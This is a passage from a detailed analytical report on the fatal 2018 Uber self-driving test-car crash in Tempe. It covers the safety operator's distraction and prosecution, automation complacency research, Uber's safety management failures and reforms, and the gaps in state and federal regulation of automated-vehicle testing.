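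Uber reported that the car did not brake hard for false alarms any more often after these changes. But the new tests were much less demanding than the old ones. Uber was driving a single one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe, and its software had also improved in other ways. The result therefore does not show whether action suppression had been necessary, or how many false alarms the March 2018 software would have produced on Mill Avenue without it.

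Uber's simulation of the crash with its newer software does little to test the new emergency rules either. The simulated car began braking so early that it did not need to brake hard. Slowing at less than 3 m/s² would have been enough to stop in time.

The lower speed itself made the car much safer. By the author's estimate, a car traveling at 25 mph under the revised braking limits could have stopped in time even if its software had recognized the danger as late as it did in Tempe. The car would be about 13 meters from the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before reaching her, and it could stop in about 11.

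## Why did the safety operator not intervene, and why was she alone prosecuted?

Uber's emergency rules relied on the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, to intervene in the final seconds. She had joined Uber ATG in June 2017, completed a three-week training course and earned a reward for her performance in the last quarter of that year. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, drugs, alcohol and inexperience as factors in the crash. It concluded that she did not intervene because she was looking at her personal phone. Her lawyers later disputed which phone she was looking at and why.

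### Where she was looking

About 15 minutes before the drive, a camera facing the driver's seat recorded Vasquez in Uber's garage taking a phone out of a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the center console, out of the camera's view. The NTSB found that she then looked down toward that spot for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest glance came on the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened. It lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 44 mph to travel about a third of a mile.

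Vasquez looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the collision. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final one began six seconds before impact, just before the sensors first detected Herzberg. Vasquez looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg, took the wheel just before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

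Police asked streaming companies for their records. According to Wired's feature *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), Hulu reported that Vasquez's personal phone started streaming the talent show *The Voice* after 9:16 p.m. and stopped at 9:59, a minute after the crash. The show was therefore playing for the whole trip.

Vasquez told federal investigators in April 2018, before Hulu replied, that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat. She said she had been using the tablet through which operators communicated with the automated system. But the tablet's log has no interactions from the last 19 minutes of the trip.

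Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, later argued in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that the police had confused her two phones. They say the phone she placed by her right knee was her work phone, which had a black case. Only her personal phone, which had a gold case, had Hulu installed. In the video, she picks up the gold phone after the crash from what appears to be the passenger seat. On this account, she was only listening to the show through the car's Bluetooth, which Uber allowed. She was looking down at messages from headquarters on Slack, a workplace chat application, which Uber required operators to follow throughout a shift. In *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the county attorney, Kratter and Morrison (2022) added that Uber encouraged operators to listen to podcasts, audiobooks or shows to stay alert.

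The lawyers' evidence about the phones is specific, and it exposes a gap in the police theory, because Hulu's records prove that the show was playing but not that Vasquez was watching it. But the lawyers' account contradicts what she told investigators about where both phones were. The lawyers cited no Slack messages from that evening because they believed that the software the police used to copy the phones could not detect them. Without those messages, nobody can compare her glances with the times of messages from headquarters. Prosecutors called the lawyers' explanation an "alternative account" that she was free to present at trial, but no trial took place.

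In both versions she was not watching the road, because she was either breaking a rule for her own entertainment or following an instruction that conflicted with her main task.

### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

The NTSB estimated, based on two moments in the car's approach, that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

Nothing blocked the view of Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was 350 feet away. But the car was still in a curve under a highway overpass, and drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own side of the road. The curve ended 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg 243 feet away. She had just entered the left through lane, where a driver looking along a straight road would normally see her. Braking to a stop from 44 mph would have taken 2.1 seconds. Subtracting that leaves 3.5 seconds to notice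 her and react from the first point, and 1.8 seconds from the second.

This method understates the time available, because a car covers less ground each second as it slows down. The author estimates that the Volvo needed about 70 feet to stop. A driver who saw Herzberg at 243 feet could therefore have continued at full speed for another 173 feet, or 2.7 seconds, before braking. From 350 feet, the driver would have had 4.3 seconds.

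The Tempe police reconstructed the crash and called it "entirely avoidable". Four nights after the crash, an officer in dark clothes stood in the road with a bicycle while a colleague drove the Volvo toward her at 5 mph. He could see her from 637 feet away. Because he knew where to look, the police reduced this distance to 143 feet for an average driver who was not expecting her. They calculated that such a driver would have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg.

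That result depends on an unusually fast reaction. According to Kratter and Morrison, the police detective told the grand jury that he always used the slowest published reaction time, which in his report was 1.25 seconds. But his conclusion assumed 0.5 seconds, faster than the published range he cited. He had also done the calculation with 1.25 seconds and found that the car would have hit Herzberg at 12 mph.

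The table compares the two distances, using the police figures for speed (43.5 mph) and braking distance (68.5 feet). All results except the two from the police are the author's estimates. The longest time, 1.7 seconds, is roughly how long Vasquez took to brake after she looked up.

| Time from noticing Herzberg to braking | Noticed at 143 feet (police) | Noticed at 243 feet (NTSB) |
|---|---|---|
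| 0.5 seconds | Stops 43 feet short | Stops 143 feet short |
| 1.25 seconds | Reaches her at 12 mph | Stops 95 feet short |
| 1.7 seconds | Reaches her at about 31 mph | Stops 66 feet short |

The distance at which a driver would have noticed Herzberg matters more here than the reaction time. Kratter and Morrison wrote that the police would have reached a "completely different conclusion" if they had started from 243 feet. But a longer distance gives the driver more room, which makes their client's position worse. Even in the 12 mph case, the car might not have hit Herzberg, because braking would have delayed it by a little over half a second and she needed only another 0.4 seconds to walk clear.

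Marc Green, a human factors expert, is more doubtful. His *Death By Uber 4* concludes that some normal drivers would not have avoided the collision. On his website, Visual Expert, he also criticizes the police for ignoring evidence that people supervising a self-driving car perform worse than people driving an ordinary one. His criticism applies to the NTSB's estimate too, because that estimate describes an attentive driver. A supervisor has to notice the hazard, realize that the car will not deal with it, and then act. The board says only that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. That seems right, and if anything slightly cautious, because slowing the car a little as it left the curve would probably have been enough.

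### Why people are poor monitors

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system by a person, typically because the system rarely fails. Watching takes effort, which appears to achieve nothing when nothing goes wrong. If a car almost never swerves, its operator can look away hundreds of times without consequence and so gets little warning that this is a mistake. The NTSB's summary of the research was that the better the automation, the more likely its operator is to become complacent and miss a failure. Researchers have found the effect in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

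One of the experiments the board cites, by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), tested the effect in a simple flight simulator. In four half-hour sessions, volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the instruments for faults. The volunteers had to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for one group, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for the other. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with constant reliability caught only about a third of the faults the system missed, compared with about four-fifths in the other group.

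In a second experiment, volunteers only had to monitor the instruments, and they were very good at catching the faults that the automation missed, however reliable it was. Complacency in these experiments therefore came partly from competing tasks. People neglected the instruments when something else needed their attention and the automation seemed predictable.

Vasquez's job resembled the harder version of the task. She had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and on the night of the crash the car had prompted her to take over only once in 39 minutes. She also had something else to look at, either the show or Slack. The comparison is limited because the volunteers worked for half an hour at a time, whereas Uber allowed its operators to drive for up to ten hours a day. Monitoring well for half an hour is weak evidence that anyone could do so for a whole shift.

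Behavior in real test cars is closer to her situation. Wired describes a 2013 Google trial in which employees commuted in self-driving cars and were told to watch the road. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept. Google ended the trial within weeks and decided to aim for cars that would need no human supervision.

Uber's operators found it easier to concentrate in the early days, when the cars made frequent and dramatic mistakes. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone in a car and reported himself. Managers then showed him video of him still typing after the car had started moving. He did not remember this, and Uber fired him. His case suggests that operators may not know how much they look away, which limits what a company can learn by asking them.

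Vasquez knew that people crossed the road in unexpected places. Her training had included motorized dummies simulating jaywalkers, and she was among the operators who told the NTSB that they routinely encountered real ones. Kratter and Morrison write that she had never encountered one on this route. If both statements are true, she had learned about the danger in training but had reason to think it was remote on Mill Avenue.

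### A typical effect or deliberate misconduct?

The NTSB called the operator's 26.5-second glance a clear example of "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". It also concluded that her prolonged distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency".

Several facts support the view that Vasquez's inattention was misconduct. Uber banned phone use in its cars and treated violations as grounds for dismissal. A poster in the Tempe garage showed a driver looking at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". Arizona law also prohibits drivers from watching video. Vasquez set up the phone before leaving the garage, and the stream began at about the same time as the trip, so the tedium of that evening's drive cannot explain either. Flavio Beltran, a Tempe operator whom Uber had fired for taking a photo on duty, rejected any comparison between his lapse and hers, telling Wired that hers was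 "going above and beyond not doing your job".

The operator's inattention may have been a typical effect of supervising an automated car. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had violated the same phone policy she broke, although it seldom reviewed the videos. It fired nine and retrained the others. Green cites research from 2017 in which people supervising automated cars spent more time on other activities as their trust in the system grew. He considers it "nonsense" to expect anyone to watch the same monotonous road with full attention for 73 circuits.

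Green is right about unbroken attention, but an operator could do the job despite some lapses. Someone whose mind wandered for a second or two at a time would probably still have noticed Herzberg after the curve. Vasquez missed her during a five-second glance down, and she spent a third of the trip looking down.

The two descriptions are also compatible. Months of uneventful trips may have taught Vasquez that the car did not need her, and she may then have decided that watching a show was harmless. That decision would be deliberate, but Uber could still have predicted that some operators would make it. The evidence does not support calling all of her conduct "typical". Researchers have established that people monitor reliable systems badly, but not that most people will stream television when their employer forbids it. The 18 violations do not settle the question either, because Uber employed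 254 operators in Tempe alone and checked too few videos to show how common phone use was.

Video from her earlier shifts might have helped explain why she looked away. Glances that grew longer and more frequent over the months would suggest complacency, while phone use from her first week working alone would make a general disregard for the rule more likely. The NTSB's published analysis of her gaze covers only the last trip, and the agency found no evidence that Uber had watched any earlier video of her.

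Her lawyers relied on both complacency and the Slack explanation, although the second leaves less for the first to explain. If Uber required her to read messages while the car was moving, then looking down was part of her job, and complacency would explain only why she felt safe doing it for so long. The fault would then lie mainly in how Uber had designed the job.

### From investigation to plea

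On the night of the crash, an officer told Vasquez that he did not expect a criminal case. In the following days, Tempe's police chief said publicly that the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether the car was driving itself or a human was driving. She based this on dashcam video in which Herzberg seems to emerge from darkness about two seconds before impact. Federal investigators who visited the site at night found that a person there could see much more than the video showed.

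The case turned against Vasquez in June 2018, when the police released the Hulu records along with their finding that the crash was avoidable. News coverage shifted from Uber to her, and some of it dwelt on an old felony conviction unrelated to the crash.

In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk announced that the state would not charge Uber, writing that there was no basis for criminal liability on the company's part. Her office made the decision because prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a possible conflict of interest over earlier work with Uber. Polk returned the case to Maricopa County.

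A grand jury indicted Vasquez in August 2020 for negligent homicide with a dangerous instrument, and she faced four to eight years in prison if convicted. To prove criminal negligence, prosecutors would have had to show a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation.

Kratter and Morrison asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. They argued, in part, that Vasquez's distraction could not be grossly negligent because complacency makes distraction typical of people who monitor automation. But common behavior can still be unreasonable, and courts do not excuse drivers for looking at their phones just because many do it. The lawyers' better argument was that prosecutors had let the jurors compare Vasquez with the driver of an ordinary car rather than with another person monitoring an automated one. The grand jury heard nothing about the research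 on complacency, which bears directly on how such a person would behave.

According to the motion, the jurors also did not hear about the NTSB's findings, Uber's removal of the second operator, or a 48-minute phone call between an Uber technical program manager and a Tempe detective. The manager had warned that Vasquez would get too much of the blame and that Uber was "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". The prosecutors replied that they did not have to present every theory that might help the defense. ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash* reports that a judge denied the motion. The ruling left the charge in place but did not decide what Vasquez had been looking at.

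On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)). Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a serious risk. It does not require proof that the defendant caused a death, so the plea left open whether an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg. The offense was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if Vasquez completed her probation, due to end in July 2026.

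Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, reportedly for a sum in the low millions, and later with her parents and son. Her daughter also sued the state of Arizona for negligence, but a court dismissed the case. No manager or engineer at Uber faced a criminal charge.

The evidence partly explains this difference. Prosecutors had video of one person looking away shortly before the crash, and she appeared to have broken a rule. Uber's failures came from many decisions by many people over months, none of which looked like a crime on its own. Uber also had an advantage in the investigation because its software was proprietary, so the police and federal investigators needed its staff to interpret the car's data. Wired reports that, at a meeting three days after the crash, Uber's representatives said their system had recognized Herzberg but had done nothing to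 avoid her, because that was the operator's job.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash and compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part designed to absorb the force of a collision. When an automated system fails, the nearest human can end up bearing "the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities", even with little control over what the system did. While a car's crumple zone protects the person inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the person's expense. This can happen without anyone intending it, as a result of how a system divides up control and how journalists report accidents.

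One of Elish's main examples is Three Mile Island. The plant's operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level and a substitute reading misled them. News outlets nevertheless blamed human error in their headlines. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident, but objects that blaming them hid the role of the people with more control over the plant, including its designers, managers and regulators.

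Vasquez had no part in writing the software's rules, and the car gave her no alert during the second when it held back its brakes. She may also have misunderstood how well the car could avoid a collision. The lawyers Kratter and Morrison say that operators once had to switch off Volvo's collision-avoidance system before leaving the garage, and that Uber later told operators it was always on. If the lawyers are right, Vasquez was counting on a backup that was off during automated driving.

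The main reply to Elish is that Vasquez had one clear duty and could have performed it. She was looking elsewhere despite having a clear line of sight to Herzberg and controls that responded to a touch, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island were watching their instruments and drew the wrong conclusion from bad information. Many of the nine fellow operators who spoke to Wired accepted that preventing crashes was their job, and took pride in it. Even Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?*, which is sympathetic to the defense, concedes at the start that she should have seen Herzberg sooner.

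Some writers question whether the duty was so clear. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, classes the car as Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, meaning that it drives itself but may prompt a person to take over. The article asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Green argues on the same basis that Vasquez could expect a warning in good time. But this describes a finished product, and Uber was testing a prototype that relied on the operator to catch what the software missed. Software cannot warn of a hazard it has missed. A stronger objection is that Vasquez had other duties. Once she no longer had a second operator with her, she also had to record events on the tablet and, by her lawyers' account, keep up with Slack.

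The reply refutes the claim that Vasquez had too little control to be responsible. She could have prevented the death with an ordinary action she had trained for, so her share of the blame was not "misattributed", as Elish says blame is in a moral crumple zone. Elish's idea fits the criminal case better, because prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The case addressed whether she should have been looking at the road that night, but not whether a company could safely rely on every operator to be looking whenever the software failed, on a route its cars had driven about 50,000 times.

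## How did the company and its regulators allow these risks?

In Tempe, Uber relied solely on one employee's attention to prevent a crash when its software missed a hazard. Uber ATG had no formal plan for managing that risk, and Arizona did not ask to see one.

### Safety culture and the four parts of an SMS

The NTSB counts values and attitudes as part of safety culture, but these are hard to inspect, so investigators looked mostly at what Uber ATG did. They compared its practices with the four parts of a safety management system (SMS), a framework that the Federal Aviation Administration promotes and ground transportation companies have also adopted.

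The first part, safety policy, covers methods, processes and responsibilities. Uber ATG employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no manager who worked only on safety. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also managed safety and was therefore responsible both for running the tests and for judging whether they were too dangerous.

Uber had individual rules, such as the phone ban and a ten-hour limit on driving. But the phone ban was part of a general policy booklet, and operators did not sign it separately, though signing separately is usual in the industry. The company's only guidance on fatigue was a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without being punished.

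Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks, because it trained operators to watch for them, but its engineers had not designed the software to account for this. Relying on operators to catch a hazard can be sensible while software is in development, but the company then needs to know how reliably they will catch it, and Uber had not worked that out. Macrae also found weak communication between the operators and the engineers, so the people who wrote the prediction rules may have heard little about the jaywalkers that operators kept encountering.

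Uber was weakest at safety assurance, which means checking that safety controls work. A camera in each car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and they usually did so after a report that someone had broken a rule. Uber told investigators that managers made random spot checks, but it could not document how many.

Uber's managers recorded a check only when they found a violation, so the 18 phone violations they found in the year before the crash could have come from 20 checks or from 2,000. Uber kept half of the operators who committed these violations, although its rules classed phone use while driving as a "critical" infraction, the most serious kind.

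Better checks would have taken little time. Uber had 16 supervisors for 254 operators in Tempe. By one estimate, watching ten minutes of video per operator each week would have taken each supervisor less than three hours. Ten minutes would usually have been enough to notice someone who looked down for a third of the time, as Vasquez did on the night of the crash.

Uber was also lax about drug testing. Its policy called for tests before employment, at random, on suspicion and after a crash. Vasquez never took one, even after the crash that killed Herzberg, when her supervisor came to the scene. The missing tests did not contribute to the crash, but they show that Uber did not enforce some of its safety rules.

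Uber did better at the fourth part, safety promotion, which covers training and communication. Its three-week course included practice on a closed track, and trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test. But supervisors applied the company's policies unevenly, which undermined what operators had learned.

"Safety culture" is a somewhat circular explanation for these risks. The NTSB inferred that Uber's culture was poor largely because safety practices were missing, then blamed the culture for their absence. Uber's specific decisions are easier to assess. One of the most important was to put a single operator in each car.

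### From two operators to one

When Vasquez joined Uber ATG in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road. The other, an "event tagger", sat beside the driver and used a laptop to follow the car's planned path and note anything unusual.

Uber combined the two jobs in September and October 2017. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the notes simple enough for one person to handle, and that the change let it run more test cars. Vasquez had started her training as a tagger and switched to the combined role on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

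The tablet simplified the notes, but the person watching the road now had to make them, and had to look away to do it. The company had also lost a second person who might spot a hazard. Vasquez looked down for 34 percent of the trip. By this report's rough calculation, if a second person had been inattentive just as often, but at unrelated times, both would have been looking away at once for about 12 percent of the trip (0.34 × 0.34). The real figure might have been higher, because taggers had a laptop to look at, or much lower, because few people would stream a television show with a colleague beside them.

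The decision to have operators work alone probably weakened the camera checks as well. Managers usually reviewed video in response to a report, and Uber encouraged operators to report themselves and each other. An operator working alone had no colleague in the car to report them, and no one ever reported Vasquez. Operators who reported themselves risked dismissal, as Adam Caplinger's case in Pittsburgh had shown.

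Uber's braking rules and its decision to switch off Volvo's system had also increased its dependence on the operator. The NTSB noted that the danger of removing one safeguard depends on which others remain. Someone at Uber therefore needed to consider these decisions together, but the company had no safety department to do it.

Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that Uber's managers had also become complacent. He said the cars were performing as well as expected or better, so the company decided it could do without a dedicated observer. Press reports from inside Uber describe the cars as much less reliable.

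### New software, ignored warnings and smooth rides

Some of the most serious allegations about Uber ATG come from news articles, which Macrae used alongside official documents. He cites his evidence for each point, so readers can tell which claims rest only on those articles.

According to NTSB documents and Uber's safety reviews, teams could put new software on public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests. Uber's reviews also found that, before the crash, staff had no reporting channel that protected them from punishment for raising safety concerns. Uber later acknowledged that judging progress by miles driven in autonomous mode, a popular measure in the industry, could create "perverse incentives".

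The following claims rest on press reports, mainly by Amir Efrati of The Information and Julie Bort of Business Insider, as Macrae summarizes them:

- One test car drove onto a sidewalk and another nearly hit a car in the next lane. Nobody reviewed either event for several days, until an experienced manager pursued them.
- The manager warned that the fleet was too large for the staff who analyzed its incidents. A few days before Herzberg's death, the manager also recommended sharing details of safety incidents more widely within the company.
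- In the three weeks before the crash, the cars averaged one disengagement, meaning a return to human control, every one to three miles. In the month before it, a car was damaged almost every other day.
- Staff had no authority to ground the fleet over a safety concern, although this was standard practice at other developers.
- Operators felt pressure to maximize their mileage, and the wish for more miles influenced the decision to use one operator per car.

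The reported disengagement rate is hard to reconcile with Landsberg's description of cars that were doing well, but it was a "raw" figure, so it probably included many trivial events. Vasquez's last trip was also smoother than the average suggests, since the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it reached Herzberg.

Other press reports connect the braking rules to passenger comfort. Uber hoped to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. Its new chief executive was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit, whose leaders wanted to impress him with a test ride. In November 2017, according to Bort, the unit adopted targets that allowed no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Within days, engineers disabled emergency braking and emergency swerving, though they soon restored the swerving.

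Uber gave investigators a different reason, the danger of false alarms. The two explanations overlap, because an unnecessary hard stop is both dangerous and unpleasant. But comfort would have been a poor reason to restrict the brakes in Tempe. Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars that same November, so only the operator would have felt a hard stop.

Macrae considers the press reports well sourced, since many drew on several people at the company and some disclosed internal emails. He also notes that parts of the public reporting are contested, and unhappy employees may have had reasons to portray Uber badly. The reports of slow reviews and discouraged staff are credible because they fit what Uber's own reviews found. The link between ride comfort and braking is less certain because it depends heavily on the timing of two decisions, which does not prove that one led to the other.

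### Uber's reforms and the sale to Aurora

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there a week later, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It reviewed its own practices and commissioned an outside review from a team led by a former head of the NTSB. By the time it returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, it had changed its software, its braking and how it managed its operators.

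| | At the time of the crash | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| People in each car | One | Two |
| Limit on time in the driver's seat | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Camera facing the operator | Recorded video that supervisors rarely watched | Sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds, and alerts a supervisor |
| Phone rule | In a general booklet | A separate document that each operator signs |
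| Drug tests | Sporadic | Regular and documented |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | Separate department with experienced safety managers |
| Stopping the tests | Staff had no authority, according to press reports | Any employee can request a halt |

The new camera system addressed the most direct failure. It would almost certainly have reacted to Vasquez's 26.5-second glance on her first lap, before the car reached Herzberg. Uber also moved its training and operational safety teams into the new department, so the people who judged the risks no longer reported to those who ran the tests. The NTSB thought that organizational changes like this might bring the greatest long-term benefit.

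The board concluded only that the reforms "begin" to address the deficiencies. When the board adopted its report in November 2019, Uber was still testing only on its slow one-mile loop, which put far less strain on operators and managers than the Tempe program had. The company did not expect to have its SMS fully in place until 2024.

In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell Uber ATG to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a web page on its automation cases, records that the board closed its recommendation to complete the safety management system (SMS) on 26 April 2024, but does not give the reason. The board can close a recommendation because the recipient has carried it out or because it no longer applies. The closure therefore does not prove that anyone finished the system Uber had planned, or that Aurora kept the other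 reforms. Uber had made these changes voluntarily, and no federal rule required a new owner to continue them.

### Arizona, California and Pennsylvania

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states regulate drivers and the use of roads. A self-driving test car does not fit this division well, because software and a person share the driving. In his 2019 Senate testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles*, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt warned that a lack of appropriate federal and state policy left the public exposed to unsafe testing.

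Arizona required little of companies that tested automated vehicles. An executive order from 2015 allowed the vehicles on public roads as long as someone, inside or outside the vehicle, could direct its movement if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies that tested cars with nobody inside to declare in writing, for instance, that a car could bring itself to a safe state if its driving system failed. The state had no process for verifying this. Uber never submitted anything, because companies that kept a person in the car did not have to.

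Arizona, like Uber, had assumed that a person in the driver's seat was an adequate safeguard. Uber had also used this assumption to argue against regulation. Macrae notes that in 2016 the company publicly claimed that California's self-driving rules did not suit its cars because the cars needed a human operator at the controls at all times. According to press reports, California then forced the cars off its roads, and Uber chose Arizona partly for its light regulation.

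The NTSB compared Arizona's rules with those of two stricter states. The table shows the rules in 2019 for tests with a person in the car.

| | Arizona | California | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application to the state | None | Compulsory | Voluntary, but all six developers applied |
| State review | None | Before the state issues a permit | Before the state issues a permit |
| Testing before public roads | No requirement | In controlled conditions | In simulation and on a closed course |
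| Operator's attention | No special rule | Must drive or actively monitor the car | Same, plus a plan to address fatigue and inattention |
| Second operator | No requirement | No requirement | Above 25 mph, unless the sole operator has enhanced training |

California adopted its first testing rules in 2014, so Arizona had a stricter model available well before the crash. Pennsylvania had no guidance of its own while Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before Herzberg's death. It published its rules in July 2018, partly in response to the crash, and its reviewers then asked all six applicants for more information before granting a permit.

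Stricter rules might not have prevented the crash. Two of California's main conditions were that companies train their operators and tell them to monitor the car, and Uber already did both. A California official who asked how Uber enforced its phone ban might have discovered that supervisors rarely watched the videos, but the conditions the board lists did not require anyone to ask. Pennsylvania's later guidance covers the failures in Tempe more directly, because it requires a plan for inattention and, at higher speeds, either a second operator or extra training.

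The NTSB acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied whether such rules make testing safer. Some may make it less safe. California requires developers to report each year how often their systems disengage. Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk, safety researchers whom the NTSB cites, warned that this requirement could have unintended effects. A company could report fewer disengagements by letting the software keep driving when it should hand over control.

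### Voluntary federal guidance

NHTSA published three policies on automated vehicles between 2016 and 2018, but none set binding rules for testing. The second, from September 2017, listed 12 areas of safety, such as detecting objects and recording data, and encouraged companies to describe their approach to each in a safety self-assessment. Submitting one was voluntary, and NHTSA did not approve or publicly evaluate them. Driver engagement was the most important problem in Tempe, but the agency only encouraged companies to "consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor it.

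By November 2019, 16 companies had submitted a self-assessment, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. Uber ATG submitted one almost eight months after the crash. The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019) quotes NTSB investigator Ensar Becic as saying some of the self-assessments "read like marketing brochures". NTSB board member Jennifer Homendy suggested that NHTSA change the subtitle of its guidance from "A Vision for Safety" to "A Vision For Lax Safety".

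Uber's modifications to the Volvo did not violate any federal vehicle standard. The standards did not require collision warnings or automatic emergency braking, so Uber could legally switch off both.

### What became of the six recommendations

The NTSB, which cannot make rules, issued six recommendations after the crash. In letters dated 11 December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked each recipient to reply within 90 days. The table combines the closing dates above with the statuses on the NTSB's web page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, which the board updated in April 2026.

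| Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the self-assessments, including how companies monitor operators | Open, unacceptable response |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattention | Open, awaiting response |
| Arizona | Have experts review each application before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
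| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both measures | Closed 15 December 2020 |
| Uber ATG | Complete its SMS | Closed 26 April 2024 |

The two closed recommendations went to organizations that could not make binding rules. The four that asked governments to act are still open.

NHTSA declined within the deadline. It argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate the safety information in self-assessments, and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety (NHTSA, 2020). It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement. It also asked the board to classify its response as acceptable, but the board has not done so.

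The agency's argument has some force against the second recommendation. Official approval based on poor measures could give the public false confidence, and the NTSB acknowledged that it is difficult to devise a standard test of what a car's software can perceive. But the argument is much weaker against the first recommendation, because companies can submit a document before everyone agrees on how to grade it. Pennsylvania was already reviewing such plans when NHTSA wrote its letter. Even without technical consensus, an official could have asked Uber important questions, such as who watched the videos of its operators and how often.

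### The rules in 2026

Federal oversight of road tests has changed little. According to the NTSB, the federal government still does not require companies to manage safety risks when they test automated vehicles on public roads. Self-assessments remain voluntary, and NHTSA does not evaluate them. Since 2021, however, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, which helps it find problems after crashes occur.

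Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA also plans to seek public comment on ways to test their performance. These efforts could eventually produce the kind of objective measures that the agency said it lacked in 2020.

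The government has also proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Until such changes take effect, the existing vehicle standards still apply, as the commentator Karl Bode pointed out on the website Techdirt in September 2026. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, obtained an exemption from those standards that summer, and NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab complies with them.

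Exemptions matter mainly for vehicles without ordinary controls. Uber's Volvo had a steering wheel and pedals, and the NTSB notes that such test cars typically need no exemption, though a state may require companies to get its approval. By April 2026, the NTSB had recorded no response from Arizona to its two recommendations, more than six years after it asked for a reply within 90 days. It therefore had no indication that the state had begun to require companies that test with a person in the car to submit an application or a plan for keeping operators attentive.

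## Which failure was the main cause?

The NTSB put the operator first. It gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and Uber's system. The reason it gave was that she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then listed five contributing factors:

- Uber ATG's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
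- Uber ATG's ineffective oversight of its operators
- Uber ATG's lack of adequate ways to deal with operators' automation complacency
- the impaired pedestrian's crossing of Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The board called the three failings at Uber "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture".

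None of these six causes is a software fault. The board discussed the software in its 19 findings, but mainly as a danger that Uber had failed to manage. In one finding it noted that the software could not classify Herzberg or predict her path, and in another it criticized the rule against braking to make a crash less severe. The closest the causal statement comes to either point is its phrase about risk assessment.

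The probable cause also depends partly on a disputed fact. Vasquez's lawyers say she was reading work messages on Slack. If they are right, she still failed to watch the road, but the words "personal cell phone" are wrong and more of the explanation lies with her employer.

### The pedestrian's part

Herzberg was crossing where Arizona law required her to yield to traffic, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north. The NTSB said the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated impairment. She could have seen the car and its headlights from 350 feet away. The board could not determine whether she did not notice the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down, and it said only that drugs "possibly" explained her decision to cross.

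Her crossing was a cause in the sense that the crash would not have happened if she had waited. But Uber could not choose who crossed in front of its cars, and the board wrote that developers should anticipate people crossing midblock when they test in cities. Tempe also treated the site as part of the problem. After the crash, the city replaced the brick path on the median with rocks that are hard to walk on and added signs facing the median.

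### Landsberg's statement

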